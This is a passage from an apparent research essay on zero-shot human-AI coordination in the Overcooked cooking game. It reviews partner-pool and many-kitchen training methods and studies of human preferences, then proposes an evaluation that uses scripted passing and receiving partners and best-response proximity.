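| 0.2 | 3.57, 3.89, 3.57 | 3.57, 1.00, 5.00 | b and c | 6 |
| 1 (ordinary) | −6.33, −5.67, 1.67 | −6.33, −7.67, 3.67 | c and c | 5 |

Of these five settings, only 0.1 leads both players straight to the best outcome. If they give less weight to bad results, noise misleads them, and if they give more, the penalty deters them. In a real task, nobody knows the right setting in advance.

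Zero-shot coordination adds another problem, because a stranger may never learn to do its part, and a frozen partner in a training pool can't learn at all. In the two-cook game, an optimistic agent ranks its options by the highest reward each has earned, which is 10 for cooperating and at most 8 for working alone. If it can't tell its partners apart, it tries to cooperate with all of them, even when so few cooperate that working alone would earn more.

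Optimism is probably more useful for building the partner pool than for training the final agent. Partners who are learning together can use it to discover passing, but the final agent has to find out what each partner actually does.

### Partners with unusual preferences

HSP gets its unusual partners by giving them private rewards. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues chose each partner's weights at random from these values:

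| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Picking up an onion from the supply | −10, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a dish from the supply | 0, 10 |
| Taking a finished soup from a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The ordinary reward for an order | 0, 1 |

None of these weights rewards passing directly. But a partner that gains 10 for picking up an onion and loses 10 for putting one in a pot has an incentive to leave each onion on a counter and go back for another. The chance of drawing both weights is one in nine, so about four of the 36 partners trained this way should have them. Yu and colleagues then kept only 18 of the 36, alongside 18 partners from MEP, so luck partly determined whether the pool included one that left onions within reach of a cook by the pots.

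The resulting agents seem to have learned to take onions. Besides the script that puts onions on any counter, Yu and colleagues tested one that puts them only on the middle counter. HSP agents scored about 148 when paired with this second script, compared with about 107 when paired with models of people in the same kitchen. MEP agents scored about 111 with the script and 110 with the models, so having onions delivered hardly helped them. FCP agents scored only 72 with the script from one of the two starting positions. Nobody counted handovers in these games, but HSP's extra 41 points are hard to explain unless its agents used the onions.

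This makes it harder to explain why HSP agents scored zero with the scripted cook that Biswas and colleagues used. That cook also put its onions on the middle counter, so a difference in onion placement is a less likely reason.

HSP did well with people too. Twelve volunteers each played 24 games in Counter Circuit, aiming for the highest score they could get. They averaged about 157 points with HSP agents, 136 with MEP and 123 with FCP, so HSP teams served roughly one more soup per game than MEP teams. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of the volunteers' feedback, only HSP agents could pass onions from both positions. These agents could therefore offer onions as well as accept them. The researchers had slowed the agents by inserting seven idle steps before each action, because people in earlier trials disliked partners that left them little to do. A fast agent might gain less by waiting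 for a person's onion.

Adding more unusual partners doesn't always help. When Yu and colleagues kept all 36 of their unusual partners, making a pool of 54, the score with models of people in Counter Circuit fell from 107 to about 84. When they used those 36 without any partners from MEP, the score was about 97. Apparently, an agent also needs practice with ordinary, competent cooks, and near-duplicates in the pool lower its score.

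### How many passers does a pool need?

A designer who knows that passing matters could add scripted passers to the pool instead of relying on random preferences to produce them. The number of passers needed depends on whether the agent can remember what its partner did.

Suppose a game consists of ten rounds of the two-cook game, and each partner either always cooperates or always works alone. An agent with memory could try cooperating in the first round, then do whatever its partner did. The totals would be:

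| Agent | Partner cooperates | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tries cooperating, then copies | 10 × 10 = 100 | 4 + 9 × 8 = 76 |
| Always works alone | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10 × 8 = 80 |

Trying to cooperate gains 60 points with a cooperator and loses 4 with a solo worker. If q is the share of cooperators in the pool, trying raises the average score when 60q > 4(1 − q), or when q is above 1/16 (about 6%). For an agent without memory, q must be above 40%. A few cooperators may therefore be enough to make trying worthwhile, provided that games are long and the agent can recognise a cooperator after one attempt.

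The pool should also include cooks who wait by the pots for onions, so that the agent can learn to offer onions as well as accept them.

### A new kitchen every game

Gessler and colleagues widened their agents' experience by starting training games from states that other agents had reached. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, changed the kitchen itself. They trained agents by self-play, without a pool of partners, but gave them a newly generated kitchen in each game. The generator works as follows:

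1. Take the walls of one of the five original kitchens, chosen at random, and remove everything else.
2. Place an onion supply, a dish supply, a pot and a serving counter where at least one cook can reach them.
3. Add a second one of each.
4. Place the cooks at random, but on opposite sides if the kitchen is divided in two.
5. Rotate about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees, and replace any that match an original kitchen.

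The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Jha and colleagues trained the agents for 3 billion timesteps and compared them with agents trained for equally long in a single kitchen using ordinary self-play, FCP or E3T. In E3T, an agent trains with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and it also learns to predict what its partner will do.

A simpler game shows why varying the environment might help agents work with new partners. Two agents stand on opposite sides of a small grid and have to reach different green squares. If the grid never changes, a pair can learn that one agent always goes up and the other down, which fails with a partner that has learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, each agent has to watch where the other is going. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, where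 perfect play scores 0.955. Because this game requires cooperation, it can't show whether the agents would cooperate when they had a choice.

In the five original Overcooked kitchens, agents from different runs of many-kitchen training averaged about 131 points together. They beat all the single-kitchen agents, even though those agents had trained in these kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents served no soups. Training the many-kitchen agents for another 100 million timesteps in one original kitchen raised their scores there but lowered their average in the new kitchens to 42.

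Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The many-kitchen agents scored higher with people than FCP agents did, but lower than E3T agents. People rated the many-kitchen agents the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and these agents had the fewest collisions. The researchers noticed that the agents tended to get out of people's way, even when this might lower the score.

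Making way for a partner is a form of cooperation, but it also helps two cooks who work separately. Both of these kitchens are non-RC, and the study doesn't report handovers, though it does map where agents went in Counter Circuit. The self-play agents settled into fixed circuits, clockwise in one run and anticlockwise in another, and seemed to use at most one pot. The many-kitchen agents moved around more evenly and spent the most time near the pots, supplies and serving counter. Any flexible cook would probably move this way, whether or not it passed onions to its partner.

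### How many of those kitchens needed two cooks?

The generator ensures that soup can be made, but it doesn't control whether one cook could make it alone. Three of the five original kitchens are undivided, so in every kitchen based on them, one cook can reach everything placed in the second step and make soup alone. By a rough estimate, these kitchens make up 60% of the total.

The remaining 40% are divided, and whether they need both cooks depends on where the items are placed. If each item is equally likely to be on either side, and the cooks can't reach anything on the other side, the chance that a given side has at least one of each of the four items is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. Counting kitchens where both sides have all four only once, at least one cook could work alone in 57% of the divided kitchens. The other 43%, or about 17% of all the kitchens, would have RC. Items on a shared counter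 would lower that figure.

The agents therefore did most of their training in kitchens where one cook was enough. The RC kitchens may still have taught them to pass onions, and a network trained on every kind of kitchen could carry the habit over to Counter Circuit. Or it might learn to pass onions only when it can't reach everything itself.

Researchers could test which of these happens by changing the mix of training kitchens. They can easily sort generated kitchens with the floor-plan test, so they could train one group of agents only in non-RC kitchens, another only in RC kitchens and a third in both. If practice in RC kitchens carries over, the second and third groups should accept more onions in Counter Circuit than the first.

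The order of training may matter too. Agents could learn to pass onions in a version of Counter Circuit with walls across the ring, then continue training after the walls are removed. Shadowing shouldn't undo this behavior as long as passing is still quicker.

### When the generator gets it wrong

Training in many kitchens doesn't guarantee good performance. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents for nearly 400 million timesteps in kitchens that their generator didn't check for solvability. Their best method used a second network to design the kitchens. Its agents averaged 13 points in the five original kitchens, less than one soup per game, and served more than one soup in only about 15% of games. With unfamiliar FCP partners, they often did only slightly better than random.

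The training methods also tended to produce kitchens with large open spaces, where a lone cook can more easily reach everything. So even a successful agent might have had little practice at passing items. Jha and colleagues used solvable kitchens and trained for more than seven times as long, and either difference could explain their better results. The agents that Kang and colleagues trained on many kitchens also did poorly in Counter Circuit.

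Varying partners and kitchens together is even harder. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner actions to many-kitchen training, the average score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training. Zhang and colleagues, however, varied both successfully.

Language models can avoid most of these training problems by writing agents as programs, but the Overcooked V2 results don't show how such programs would behave in layouts where one cook is enough. A designer could ask a model for a cook that takes any onion left on the middle counter. That would probably work in Counter Circuit, but only because the designer already knew how the stranger would try to cooperate.

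## What should a test with unseen partners reward and report?

One could object that none of this matters as long as the soup gets served. Two cooks who serve eight soups while working separately have done the job, and an agent that never uses its partner's onions may simply have found a reliable way to cook.

Working alone is also the safest choice with an unknown partner, because it has the highest minimum score. In the two-cook game, a cook who works alone earns the team at least 4 points whatever its partner does. A cook who tries to cooperate earns 10 with a willing partner, 4 with one who works alone, and nothing with one who stands idle.

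Handovers also have drawbacks. Passing an onion over a counter takes two extra actions, because one cook puts it down and the other picks it up. In Counter Circuit this saves a long walk, but in Cramped Room it saves almost nothing. Biswas and colleagues also found that a few of their participants liked to cook by themselves.

These points justify working alone at the start of a game, but much less once the partner has shown what it is doing. If the partner has put three onions on the counter and gone back for a fourth, the agent has good reason to expect more onions. Taking them would earn the team 10 points. Ignoring them would earn only 4, less than two cooks would earn working separately.

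A decent score may also come mostly from the person. Someone who gives up on a useless agent and cooks alone still serves soup, and the agent gets as much credit as the person.

A partner may also lose trust in an agent that ignores its offers. A person who has put out several onions that the agent didn't use may stop offering them, and then the agent gets no further chance to use them. This claim is the hardest to support, because most of the evidence comes from other games.

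### What people want from a partner

The closest evidence on ignored offers comes from Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules, and the other learned by other-play, which was designed for coordination with strangers.

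Scores with the other-play agent and SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt that it understood them better. Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 points with the other-play agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

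A hint, like an onion left on the counter, takes effort to give and is wasted if the partner doesn't use it. After the other-play agent failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," and no longer saw the point of working with it. According to Siu and colleagues, when people reported a low mental workload with this agent, it was often because they had given up on it. Scores rose from the first three games to the last three, apparently because people were adapting to the game and their partners.

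Hanabi players can't see their own cards, though, so they depend on hints. A partner who ignores hints does more damage than a Counter Circuit cook who fetches its own onions.

In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played four games with each of two programs drawn from a set of eight. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, so the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without a program that played at random, the correlation was 0.20, or 4% of the variation. Some learned agents were among the best liked this time, so people don't seem to object to learned partners as such.

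Participants did object to visible blunders. They could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card couldn't be played. People may see walking past an onion on the counter as the same sort of mistake, but a card game can't test that.

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) let people leave. In its game, Coins, two players gain points by picking up coins, but taking a coin of the other player's colour leaves that player worse off. Across three experiments with 501 people, participants' impressions of the agent predicted their preferences better than the score did.

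In the third experiment, 301 people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with it or alone. A model based on how warm and competent they found the agent fitted these choices better than one based on their score (a pseudo-R² of 0.24 against 0.10, where 1 is a perfect fit). Warmth made people more likely to stay, while competence had no significant effect.

A person in Counter Circuit has a similar choice, since they can stop offering onions and cook alone. But the cold agents in Coins were selfish, while two cooks who share every point have no conflict of interest. People may see an agent that ignores their onions as incompetent rather than cold, and the experiment gives little reason to think that apparent incompetence would drive them away.

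### Preference and score in the kitchen

In Overcooked, people mostly prefer the agents they score well with. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents, and FCP came first in both score and preference. Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of agents generally agreed with the scores. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' manager-and-worker agents scored higher than the agents they were compared with, and people preferred them in 58% of comparisons in a group of 47 and 65% in a group of 24.

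People do not always prefer the agents that score higher. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, agents trained with an imitation of human players delivered about as many soups as agents trained in a group with one another, yet people preferred the agents trained with the imitation (p = 0.003). Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that agents trained with such imitations got better ratings than agents trained with FCP partners, although their scores were generally lower. This second comparison is weaker because different participants rated the two kinds of agent.

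In the clearest exception, Jha and colleagues' many-kitchen agents got better ratings than E3T agents despite lower scores. People rated a version with extra training in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01). They may have rated these agents highly for keeping out of the way rather than for accepting onions.

None of these kitchen studies compares ratings of agents that accept offers with ratings of otherwise similar agents that don't. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study rated the agents' responsiveness in Counter Circuit slightly above neutral, even though the agents had ignored most of their offers. If ignored offers damage trust in a kitchen, the damage was too small to produce bad ratings in Counter Circuit.

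### When working alone is a fault

An agent is at fault if it fails to adapt when its partner's behaviour makes cooperation the better reply. Ignoring a partner's passes loses the team points whether or not the partner minds, so the case for a better test doesn't depend on trust.

A low handover count is therefore not a fault in itself. With a partner who cooks alone and never looks at the counter, the right number of handovers may be zero. An agent that keeps leaving onions for such a partner also fails to adapt to its partner.

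Adapting is also different from going along with whatever the partner does. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents may have lost points by adapting to people who played badly. If someone passes onions so slowly that the agent could fetch them faster, the agent does better to fetch them itself. People may still prefer an agent that goes along with them, which is a reason to report their opinions separately from the score.

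### Scoring an agent against the best response

To tell whether an agent has adapted, one needs to know what a well-adapted agent would have scored with the same partner. Wang and colleagues provide a measure of this, called best-response proximity:

BR-Prox(π, π₂) = J(π, π₂) / J(BR(π₂), π₂)

Here π is the agent's policy, π₂ is the partner's, and BR(π₂) is the best response to that partner. A proximity of 1 means no policy could have done better with this partner. An agent that scores 80 has a proximity of 1 if the partner stands idle and the best response also earns 80, but only 0.4 if the partner passes onions and the best response earns 200.

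In practice, researchers have to train an agent to approximate the best response. If that agent falls short, the measure overstates how well other agents do and can exceed 1. Wang and colleagues train each partner and its best response at the same time, so shadowing could lead both to learn to work separately. A scripted passer avoids this problem because it passes onions from the start, so the learner benefits as soon as it begins using them.

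They also choose partners sensibly. Two partners can behave differently but have the same best response, so the method selects partners whose best responses differ as much as possible. In Counter Circuit, this evaluation ranked five training methods in exactly the same order as their scores with real people. In Coordination Ring, the rank correlation was 0.90. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only five methods and doesn't show that the measure detects cooperation.

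Their way of combining the results is less suitable here. They take the inter-quartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has a proximity of 0.9 with 16 partners and zero with four who pass onions. The ordinary mean is 0.72, but the inter-quartile mean is 0.9 because all four failures are in the lowest quarter. They also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the values, which would exclude the same failures.

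### Four partners and two kitchens

A test of adaptation could use Counter Circuit with four scripted partners:

- An idle partner does nothing.
- An independent partner makes its own soups and ignores the middle counter.
- A passing partner keeps putting onions on the middle counter and never cooks.
- A receiving partner waits by the pots, cooks the onions it finds on the middle counter and serves the soup, but never fetches onions.

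The agent should work alone when paired with either of the first two partners, take onions from the third, and supply onions to the fourth. The idle partner should stand where the passing partner works. Otherwise, a difference between the agent's scores with these two partners might come from a blocked corridor rather than from the passed onions.

The second kitchen would be the walled version of Counter Circuit, where one side has only onions, so every soup requires a handover (RC). Agents should train in both versions, because an agent that has never trained with the walls might fail for that reason alone.

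Only the passing and receiving partners are useful in the walled kitchen. With the other two, even the best response scores zero, so proximity to it is undefined. The walled kitchen therefore tests whether the agent can do its half of a handover, and the open kitchen tests whether it does so when it has a choice.

A test that uses only RC kitchens can still measure other kinds of adaptation. *NestRL* (2026) uses a required-coordination version of Overcooked in which each partner can prepare only two of six recipes, so a good agent has to work out which two, though it doesn't have to decide whether to cooperate.

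We shouldn't expect an agent to reach a proximity of exactly 1 with every partner, because it has to find out what kind of partner it has, while the best response was trained for that partner. In the ten-round version of the two-cook game, the agent lost 4 points out of 80 by trying once to cooperate with a solo worker. The resulting proximity of 0.95 is reasonable for an agent that had to learn how its partner behaves.

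### Two agents with the same average

The table gives hypothetical results for two agents in the open kitchen. Each cell in the score columns shows the agent's average score, then its best-response proximity. The last two columns show the number of onions that passed between the agent and its partner.

| Partner | Best response's score | Agent A | Agent B | Onions passed, A | Onions passed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
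| Idle | 80 | 80 / 1.00 | 40 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 160 | 160 / 1.00 | 120 / 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Passing | 200 | 80 / 0.40 | 120 / 0.60 | 0 of 4 offered | 18 of 20 offered |
| Receiving | 200 | 80 / 0.40 | 120 / 0.60 | 0 | 18 |
| Mean | 160 | 100 / 0.70 | 100 / 0.61 | – | – |

Agents A and B both average 80 points across two partners, one idle and one who passes onions, but only B adapts. A is an excellent solo cook who scores 80 with either partner, so the passer's work adds nothing. B is a slow cook who makes two soups (40 points) beside the idle partner and six (120 points) with the passer's help. Even the best cook could not earn 120 points alone, so B must be using the onions.

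The response rates confirm this. The middle counter in this example holds four onions, and A never clears it, so the passer can make only four offers. B keeps clearing it and gets 20 offers. Counting ignored offers would give 4 for A and 2 for B, which makes them look much more alike than response rates of 0% and 90% do. Neither agent should lose marks for exchanging no onions with the independent partner.

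Averaging the proximities would be a mistake, because it puts A ahead by 0.70 to 0.61. Dividing by the best response's score makes each point earned with an idle partner count two and a half times as much as one earned with a passer. The report should therefore list the results for each partner separately and highlight the lowest, which is 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B.

A high response rate isn't enough either. An agent that always tried to cooperate might score 0, 80, 200 and 200 with the four partners. Its average of 120 would beat both A and B, but it would serve no soup with a partner who had stopped playing.

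Testing A in the walled kitchen would help explain its results. If A scored 180 there with the same passer, that would show that it can use a partner's onions and that its low score in the open kitchen came from not adapting. If it scored zero, it would still need to learn that skill.

Choosing between A and B requires knowing how common each type of partner is, as well as the test results. If idle and independent partners are equally common, A and B will do equally well when half of all partners pass or receive, B will do better when more than half do, and A will do better when fewer do. A designer who knows that most people in a kitchen like to work separately could reasonably choose A.

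The results should include 95% confidence intervals, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They should also cover several training runs, because agents may happen to learn passing in one run but not in another.

### Adding real people

Nobody can train a best response to a particular person from a few short games, and people change how they play over time. A study with people could instead have each participant play one round alone before playing with the agents. If the team later scores no more than the person did alone, the agent has probably contributed little. The study should also report how often each side accepted the other's offers.

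Questionnaires can add what the recordings miss. After each game, Zhang and colleagues asked participants two separate questions: whether the agent had adapted to them, and whether it had often got in their way. The separation matters because an agent can stay out of the way without adapting in any other respect.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two longer questionnaires, developed in three studies with 409 people. The studies covered a cooperative card game, work with language models and a decision-support system. Both questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners. One has separate questions about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and support, and the agent's. If someone rates their own contribution high and the agent's low, they probably did most of the work.
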